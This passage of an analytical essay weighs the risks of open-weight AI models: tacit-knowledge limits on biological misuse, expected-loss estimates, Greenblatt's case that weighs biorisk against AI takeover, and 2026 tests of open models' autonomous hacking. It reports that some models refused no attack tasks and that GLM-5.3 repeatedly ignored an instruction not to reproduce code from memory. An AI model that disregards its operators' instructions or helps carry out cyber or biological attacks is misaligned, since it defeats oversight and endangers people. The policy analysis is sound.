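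Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) seems less compatible with his view. Published on 16 November, it is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Agentic threat activity means attacks in which AI agents carry out steps themselves. The report covers misuse of Google's closed model, Gemini, as well as tools from outside Google. A threshold in AI-run attacks would be evidence against the expectation of only gradual change. It would count against open weights in particular only if attackers used them for work they could not have done with a closed model.

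The theft from the exchange Binance shows how hard it can be to tell what part AI played in a hack. In late October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release, Binance paused withdrawals after hackers had apparently stolen billions in cryptocurrency. The date and size of the theft don't establish which software the thieves used or whether they could have succeeded without AI, though they made it easy to suspect the new models.

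Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for many years, so another one is weak evidence of a new danger. The Binance theft should count for very little on either side of the debate about open weights.

### How much a quiet period proves

Critics of Lambert's argument can reply that misuse of open models is unusually hard to see. Lanham told Axios that an attacker can run such a model "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Even much of the American economy's lawful use of Chinese open models is hard to track, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Investigators may learn that a criminal used an open model if they seize the criminal's computer, but they often never reach it.

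Missing logs explain why few incidents are attributed to open models, but they do not explain an absence of disasters, if there has been one. People would notice a large attack even if they could not identify the model behind it.

The harm may also come late. Criminals need time to learn to use a new model, as Baker's remarks suggest, and large operations take time to prepare. An operation that began with GLM-5.3 in September might not become public until 2027.

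How much should two quiet months change anyone's mind? Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that open models cause no disasters and that they cause them at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. If they do cause disasters, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is:

Chance of no disaster = *e*^(−*rt*)

If disasters happened once a year on average, two months would pass without one about 85% of the time, so two quiet months should lower the person's belief in the danger only from 50% to about 46%. If they happened once a month on average, two quiet months would occur only 14% of the time, and the belief should fall to about 12%.

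Poor records weaken this evidence. Suppose disasters happen once a month on average, but investigators trace only a quarter of them to an open model. The chance of two months with no traced disaster is then about 61%, and the belief should fall only to 38%. The evidence would be weaker still if disasters were less frequent in the first months, while criminals are still learning.

Lambert's quiet month was therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious disasters soon after a release, but much weaker evidence against rare disasters or damage that builds up slowly. He acknowledged in his first post that a real answer would take years. Before then, developers will have to decide whether to publish several more generations of models.

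## The view that hands-on skill limits biological misuse

Lambert argues that an exploit is only one step in a cyberattack. A similar argument about biology is much older than language models. People who make it accept that a model can give a beginner good written instructions, but they doubt that the beginner could carry them out. Laboratory scientists know many things they have never written down, and they may be unable to write some of them down.

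### What a recipe leaves out

A bread recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic. An experienced baker recognises that point by touch, and adds a little water on a dry day without thinking about it. A beginner doesn't know what the dough should feel like, and may stop too early or ruin it with extra flour. More detailed instructions would help a bit, but an afternoon beside a baker would probably help more.

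This kind of skill, which people learn by practice and struggle to pass on in writing, is called tacit knowledge. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which most people can pick out of a huge crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi thought crafts pass from person to person in a similar way. In a passage that *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* quotes, an apprentice watches a master at work and "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art".

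In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge by visiting six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which American laboratories had already built. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of his work, no one succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had learned something crucial through personal contact. Sometimes even the teachers didn't know what they were passing on. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and scientists who copied a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered.

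A later case took much longer to resolve. Physicists in Moscow reported that a small sapphire cylinder, once set vibrating, rang for longer than Western laboratories could achieve. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the measurement, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal without absorbing its energy. The Russians hung it from a thread greased with oil from their own skin, and some people's skin was too dry or too oily.

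Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that someone else needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in it, as drivers learn the unwritten habits of local traffic. Collins thinks relational knowledge is the easiest to make explicit and collective knowledge the hardest.

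### Slow feedback at the bench

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, applied these ideas to biological weapons in an article and a 2014 book, both titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argues that the scarce requirement for making biological weapons is skill. Governments, in her account, based their view of the danger on nuclear weapons, which require a scarce material that states can guard. Because biological materials and equipment have many peaceful uses and are much easier to obtain, officials concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

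Her colleague Kathleen Vogel makes a related criticism in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Vogel argues that security analysts work within a "technological frame", concentrating on equipment and published methods and neglecting the people who have to use them. One of her cases is a New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s. Some people saw the work as a blueprint for terrorists because the scientists had used commercial supplies and information from the internet. Vogel found that the work depended on a low-tech preparation step that some members of the laboratory did better than others. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year learning the step but could not make it work after returning home.

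People who doubt that a downloaded model gives large uplift argue first that it can't supply the materials, equipment, time and trained people that laboratory work needs. A model can recommend supplies and describe a technique, but a person still has to do the work and wait for living things to grow, so feedback can take days or weeks. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that one failure can waste weeks or even months of work.

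It is also often hard to tell why an experiment failed. When a program crashes, the error report may point to the faulty line, but when cells die in a dish, the cause could be wrong instructions, poor handling, or a change in the room or the water. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes scientists who repeat what they believe is exactly the same procedure, fail repeatedly, and then succeed without learning why.

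Suppose, in a made-up example, that a failure has ten equally likely causes and each takes two weeks to test. Finding the real cause by testing them one at a time would take five or six tests on average, or about 11 weeks. If a computer could run each test in a minute, the same search would take about five and a half minutes.

A downloaded model therefore can't make and check thousands of attempts at a laboratory procedure, as it can when attacking a copy of a program. Someone with time for only three attempts has the 14% chance of success from the earlier example, rather than the 92% chance that 50 attempts gave.

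Slow feedback also makes open weights less of an advantage in biology. A hacker with a private copy can make endless attempts that no host can notice or block, but in biology the pace of laboratory work limits the number of attempts, whoever hosts the model. Privacy still helps someone planning misuse, because a closed model's host could notice suspicious questions over a year of learning, whereas nobody could notice them if the person ran an open model on a private computer.

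### What the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former members of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. Several at first said it would be easy for terrorists to make a biological weapon. When she asked them to go through the whole process, they kept adding skills the terrorists would need, and concluded that it would be much harder than they had thought.

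Their own careers suggest the same. In the 1970s the Soviet government opened a new institute and staffed it with excellent virologists. Even with training from experienced weapons scientists from elsewhere, the virologists needed about five years to learn the specialised work. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

In the Soviet case most relevant to AI, one institute sent another a sample of a weapon it had developed and 400 pages of documentation. The second institute tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. Even with help from the original developers, it then took three more years to produce a weapon, and the result differed from the original. A language model can write 400 pages in a few minutes, but the second institute had that much documentation and still failed.

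Historians also blame the way the Soviet programme was organised. In a scholarly discussion of the 2014 book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*) describe institutes built far apart, political interference and staff who falsified results. Secrecy kept useful discoveries from spreading between teams. The programme produced enormous quantities of weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered organisms in its last 20 years, when it had more money and people than ever.

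Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. It had money and a stable base, but its members had little relevant expertise. When it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid detection, it lost some of the skill it had built up. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American officials had exaggerated how easy such weapons were to make in order to mislead terrorists.

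Secrecy creates a problem that better instructions don't solve. A covert group has to choose people it trusts, and they may not know the work. South Africa's secret programme put a dentist in charge of one facility because he was loyal. Covert groups also keep their members apart for safety, so a person who is stuck may never meet the colleague who could help. A model might reduce this problem by advising one person on many subjects, but it couldn't replace colleagues who had done the work themselves.

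### How much a few failures can prove

The 2014 book covers five programmes, only one of them run by terrorists, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that this group, Aum, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. The sample also includes only programmes that were eventually discovered. She explains their failures in hindsight, when a theory with many possible causes of failure can explain almost any failure.

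Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the roundtable, complained that it didn't clearly define success. She replied that she meant a weapon that works when delivered and can cause mass casualties. That definition excludes the Rajneeshee group's salmonella attack in Oregon, which she describes as crude and localised. So the historical record doesn't show that small attacks are difficult.

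Hymans also pointed out that armies want weapons that are predictable on the battlefield, a higher standard than a group that only wants to kill would need to meet. His example was a 1979 leak from a Soviet facility, which he said might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that this was an accident involving an unfinished product. That is true but doesn't really answer him, since an unfinished product could evidently be very dangerous.

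Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thought the Soviet programme was so badly run that it was a poor test of what genetic engineering could achieve. The same objection applies to using it as evidence about AI. If fear and bad management caused most of the failures, a better-run group might need much less time, with or without a model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that no single cause explains the results. South Africa's scientists, for example, were free of political interference, but their director used that freedom for personal gain. Recognising several causes makes her account of the programmes more convincing, but it also obscures how much of the failure was due to missing hands-on skill.

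### Whether a model can supply the skill

A skill can be "tacit" without being permanently out of reach. Lowney (2026) notes in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins accepts that both relational and bodily knowledge can in principle be made explicit. For example, anyone who knew about the short lead on the laser could have described it in one sentence. According to the blog Commoncog, drawing out what experts know can take researchers weeks or months. Giving models this knowledge may take less work, because scientists already mention many small tricks in forums and online notebooks.

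Lowney also recalls that Collins and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus each argued, for different reasons, that computers would never drive cars. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so confident claims about which skills machines can never acquire deserve some suspicion. But riding in a driverless taxi doesn't teach the passenger to drive. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle, and Collins concluded that because a robot might use it, the skill was less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's ability doesn't change what the human rider knows. The objection seems right for someone working by hand, though written rules would help that person much more if a machine could carry them out.

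A model can also coach someone without putting the whole skill into words, if it can use a photograph of a failed experiment and the person's account of what they did to suggest what to check first. In the invented example with ten possible causes, a model that correctly narrowed them to two would cut the average search from 11 weeks to three. OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2025, which is good evidence that models can do some of this.

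Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she doubted a machine could capture the skill of judging whether cells look healthy. She also warned that people who can't evaluate a model's advice may waste their resources on bad suggestions, and gave the example of quotations that ChatGPT had made up. Models have improved much since then, so those examples are now weaker evidence. Bad advice is still a problem, because a beginner may need weeks to discover that it is wrong. Even experts with good information have to check it. Soviet physicists who obtained an American nuclear design through a spy still had to repeat the calculations and laboratory work.

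Kits and machines can replace some skills altogether, but their users may still depend on other people's skills. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi claimed that a home bread-making machine had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. Collins and Ribeiro tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* (2007) by making bread with and without a machine. They concluded that the machine copies only a few of the baker's actions and works because other people supply what is missing. Similarly, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that laboratory kits create new problems, which users often have to ask colleagues about, and that a colleague's solution may fail in another laboratory.

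One difficulty for this view is that people can sometimes get a result without the skill that normally produces it. A bread machine, for example, makes bread for people who can't bake. Collins and Ribeiro explain well why it works, but its user doesn't need a baker's knowledge. Contract laboratories raise the same difficulty because their staff have skills that a customer lacks. Defenders of the view can reply that outside staff may ask questions or refuse the work, and that the customer still has to combine the results. Such services therefore shift the barrier from the customer's own skill to other people's willingness to help.

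### What experiments should find

If hands-on skill is the main limit, AI should improve written plans more than laboratory results. Beginners with a model should choose methods and supplies more quickly and get further through the early stages, but most should still fail to finish. Watching someone do the work should help more than reading about it. People with some laboratory experience should gain more than beginners from the same advice, because they can tell when it is wrong and have the skill to use it.

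The first large trial fits some of these predictions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and few finished the core tasks with or without AI. Those with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the models also gave some participants wrong answers, a gap in written knowledge that better models could fix, so the low completion rate doesn't by itself show that novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

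The length of a trial matters too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people usually need to work together for several months to a year to pass on tacit skills. If so, even a good human teacher might not make much difference in eight weeks, and a disappointing result for AI over that period would be weak evidence of what it could teach in a year. A longer trial could include a third group taught by experienced scientists. If that group succeeded and the AI group did not, the view that hands-on skill limits misuse would have much stronger support. If the AI group did nearly as well as the group taught by scientists, hands-on skill would be a much weaker barrier than proponents of the view assume.

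## The view that biology is the greater danger even if uplift is small

Even if the need for hands-on skill stops almost everyone who tries to make a biological weapon, with or without AI, some people would still worry more about biology than about hacking. A typical cyberattack harms one organisation and its customers, but a single successful attack with a disease that passes from person to person could kill millions. Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney writes that biological weapons made with the help of open models could do as much harm as a general nuclear exchange, or more.

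### Harm that nobody can call back

After a cyberattack, a company can often restore its files from backups, and the software's developer can write a patch for everyone else. Nobody can patch people in the same way, and even *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post that starts from a strong presumption in favour of openness, warns that human bodies are a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Vaccines help, but a disease keeps spreading while people develop and distribute them. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but their victims can disconnect and rebuild infected machines.

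Published weights can't be recalled either, so a model stays available to people who haven't yet thought of misusing it. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to groups with resources like a developer's, and note that publication gives all of them access at once. They therefore want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Open models also tend to refuse less, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that no open model came close to the most cautious models at declining dangerous queries.

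The permanence of an open-weight release adds less to the risk of any one model when rivals soon publish equally capable ones. If a rival does so six months later, an attacker ten years from now could use the rival's model instead, so a developer who held back alone would have prevented only six months of added risk.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open models add 200 hacking incidents a year, each causing a loss of 1 unit, and a 0.01% annual chance of a biological disaster causing a loss of 10 million units. The added expected loss per year is then 200 units from hacking and 1,000 from biology.

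Expected loss from hacking = 200 × 1 = 200

Expected loss from biology = 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000

The expected loss from biology is five times that from hacking, although in almost every year the biological disaster would not happen. If the probability of that disaster is ten times smaller, at 0.001%, the expected loss from biology falls to 100 and hacking becomes the greater danger. The two expected losses are equal at 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

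Nobody has measured the probability of a biological disaster, and waiting would not reveal it, because a century would probably pass without one whether the annual chance were 0.01% (about 99% likely) or 0.001% (about 99.9% likely). A laboratory trial can estimate how often beginners complete a task, but it can't show how many people would attempt an attack, whether the police would stop them, or whether the disease would spread.

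The example also leaves out disasters caused by hacking. A 0.001% chance of a 10-million-unit collapse of the power grid would add another 100 units to hacking's total.

### Experts' estimates

Without measurements, researchers have turned to expert judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by lone individuals or very small groups, using six parameters that include how many people have the necessary skill, how many of them would try, and how many people an epidemic would kill. In its main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and helps attackers plan. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

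Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to about 13%, so the top is roughly 85 times the bottom. In the invented example, a factor of five was enough to make biology no longer the greater danger. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his work and gave similar, slightly lower estimates. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they worked from the same sparse record of past attacks.

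*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, which asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the 1.5% estimate now applies. But since most participants were so wrong about when AI would pass the test, they may also have misjudged how much passing it would raise the risk.

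The median expert also thought safeguards could reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza. Those safeguards combined closed weights, protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. We therefore can't tell from the survey how much of the reduction would come from keeping weights closed.

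Developers have supplied little of the missing evidence. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's evaluations met all four standards they propose for open weights, and most met none.

### Greenblatt's "tax in blood"

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, thinks publishing open-weight models may be worth it even though it could cause a great many deaths. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* he guesses that publishing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. This estimate is relative to a world where no developer publishes such a model and closed models have strong safeguards, so it doesn't measure how many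 deaths a single developer could prevent by withholding its model.

Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000 deaths, so reaching his total would take either a probability nearer 0.3% or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. He does expect a few extreme events to cause much of the harm, and he worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others. Righetti's main scenario has a larger increase in probability, about 0.9 percentage points, but a typical epidemic in it kills only 2.5 million people. The two estimates of added deaths differ about eightfold, partly because they cover different kinds of event.

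Greenblatt would consider publication harmful on those costs alone. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. But he sees an even greater danger that much more capable AI systems will escape human control, and this changes his conclusion. Researchers outside AI companies can retrain an open model, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. He thinks this research, together with greater public awareness of what AI can do, probably prevents more deaths than open weights cause.

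That conclusion depends on another probability nobody has measured. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people in a world of 8 billion. A year of publication that caused 100,000 deaths would prevent as many if it reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000. That seems like a small reduction, but there is no good way to check whether safety research on open models achieves it, or whether publication also speeds up dangerous AI development.

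One reader commented that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing only small models, which would be less useful to an attacker. Another reader replied that researchers already used a mid-sized Llama model and would move to larger ones as their tools improved.

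Greenblatt calls publication "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he doesn't campaign for it. He also thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against publishing models at this level of ability. He says the benefit would shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. He would probably oppose publishing models that could greatly speed up AI research or spread and sustain themselves without human help. He is less sure about models that could speed up weapons research, but expects the biological risk to be much higher by then.

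### Novices and people with some training

Some people who worry about biology think that trials of novices, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, test the wrong group. A person with some training knows what to ask, can often recognise a bad answer, and may lack only one technique.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of making up for any one missing skill. Someone who lacks one skill succeeds half the time, while someone who lacks four succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If real uplift works like this, trained people will benefit first, and trials of novices could keep showing little uplift for some time after the danger has grown.

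There are early signs that AI helps trained people. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents let experts test and revise far more designs than before. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic stopped users whose work could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Such experiments can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic said the cases were not evidence that biological threats were imminent. Anthropic could find these five cases only because it hosts the models itself.

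The usual reply is that few people have the training, and those who do need a model less. For example, the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, on a US Army biodefence scientist. Trained people also have careers to lose, colleagues who might notice something odd, and employers who control access to materials.

Righetti's estimates let us compare these arguments. The last two columns below show the product of his figures for the number of people in each group, the share with the skill, and the share of those skilled people who would try in a given year. They leave out the chance that someone stops the attack.

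| Group | People | Able to make a virus, before and after AI help | Share of skilled attempts before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 53% | 9% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 35% | 69% |
| Everyone else in the model | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 12% | 21% |

The PhDs gain the most per person, as critics of novice trials would expect, but the graduates account for most of the attempts after AI help because there are many more of them. The table can't settle the dispute, because the gains are assumed and the willingness to attack is a guess. But it suggests that a trial of people with a science degree and little laboratory experience would be at least as informative as a trial of specialists.

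Researchers often don't say which attackers their participants are supposed to represent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they specify this before testing, including the attacker's prior knowledge, money, organisation and available time. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on one of its open models, already separates the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill from the spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled people. Meta judged that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe in either case.

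### Whether this argument proves too much

If the imagined loss is large enough, a tiny probability can seem to justify almost any restriction, even restricting access to biology textbooks. The same reasoning can also support publication, as Greenblatt's essay shows, because a tiny reduction in an enormous danger would outweigh many deaths.

Critics also think the focus on extreme cases draws attention away from more likely ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Their concern is reasonable, since it is much easier to check whether a safeguard has reduced a common harm than a rare one.

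But the experts' estimates are not tiny. A risk of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a decade. Still, a large expected loss doesn't justify every restriction, because restrictions cause losses too. In the invented example, a measure that halved the 1,000-unit biological loss would be worthwhile if it caused 50 units of loss elsewhere, but not if it caused 900.

### Whether modest uplift is enough

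People who worry about severity often agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that AI's uplift in biology is modest so far. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on safeguards, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". But Brent and McKelvey, also at RAND, concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

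The two views differ on how reassuring modest uplift is. If the need for hands-on skill stops 99 out of 100 attackers, someone who emphasises skill sees a strong barrier, while someone who emphasises severity wants to know how many people will try, since one in 100 would still get through. The handful of weapons programmes that historians have studied don't show how many will try, and the barrier may not last. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening".

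A company that publishes weights therefore has to judge in advance whether uplift will stay modest after years of fine-tuning and better laboratory tools.

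## How well downloadable models hack in tests

In the second half of 2026, government institutes, security companies and researchers tested how well open models could hack without human help. In July, one of the strongest open models stalled about a third of the way through a simulated attack on a weakly defended company. By December, another open model could sometimes break into a simulated network with ordinary protections, though it failed on a harder network that the newest closed models had beaten.

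### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI's July study of the lag used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for technical people who knew little about security, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for people with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

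At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. An average alone could have hidden poor results on hard tasks. But the hardest level has only eight tasks, so consistently solving one more would raise a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points.

The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing roughly level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was never among the leaders at hacking.

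AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem but not the first.

The open models were also cheaper, though that only helps on tasks they can solve. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices but ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

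CAISI also put GLM-5.2 four months behind the leading models in hacking, but found that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's estimates, GLM-5.2 was therefore about two months closer to the leading models in hacking than in overall ability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did better on tightly defined technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research, which fits its stall partway through AISI's range.

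### Kimi K3 completes an attack

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own service and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. The British and American institutes tested it together before then. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well behind the leading US models at turning known flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The top US models ran code of their own choosing on an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 bugs, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

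Kimi K3 looked more capable on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, which put Kimi K3 about three months behind. But the two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten, so Kimi K3 was still much less reliable.

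UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 allowed them to run only a few tests. They also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Public users would have faced those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues noted this ranking when they published Anthropic's own tests on 29 September. In those tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance.

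The improvement over Kimi K3 is too big to put down to luck. If Kimi K3 had a 12% chance of succeeding on each of the 41 bugs, it would fail on all of them only about 0.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the testers may have set the two models up differently, but only a large difference in set-up would explain the gap.

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the best closed models, which had also improved. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. With six hours per task, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

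Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had reported a similar increase on ExploitBench.

Irregular tried GLM-5.3 on 13 longer scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. Pogorelec reports that the model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

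"At least once" is a generous standard because a model that succeeds in one of many tries gets the same credit as one that always succeeds. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. This gap and AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that open models trail closed ones by more on long attacks than on short tasks.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. An attacker may not mind how a model gets its answers, but an agent that ignored instructions inside a victim's network would probably be a problem for them.

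### The patch gap in Firefox

Open-source developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. While it lasts, an attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix and use it against people whose software is still vulnerable. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers could do it.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment that Lambert discussed, in which GLM-5.3 built web pages that could copy a Firefox user's files. For each version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

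Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, or about $17,000 per version. Epoch says it was imitating an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but the total seems high for such a hacker. Epoch spent some of the money on early experiments and on building a realistic test environment cut off from the internet, and a criminal might not need all of that. A criminal who obtained someone else's finished set-up would pay closer to $1,000.

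The attacks are also less dependable than six successes out of six suggests. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw as well as the one that the fix revealed. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which repaired it on 27 October. The next attack should therefore be harder, though GLM-5.3 or a stronger model might find another way in.

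Epoch spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and they all failed. ExploitBench also involves Chrome, but it gives the model a flaw in one component. To attack a Chrome user, the model has to find a usable flaw in the current version and get past the rest of the browser's protections. So GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits don't mean that it could have compromised Chrome 50 times. Ament and colleagues still don't regard Chrome as safe, since better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed.

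The Firefox result is in some ways the most worrying of the year's tests, because the target was current software with about 200 million users rather than a network built for testing. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, interrupted the work. But Epoch measured what GLM-5.3 could do and had no comparison group working without the model. Epoch makes no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

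### Hardened networks

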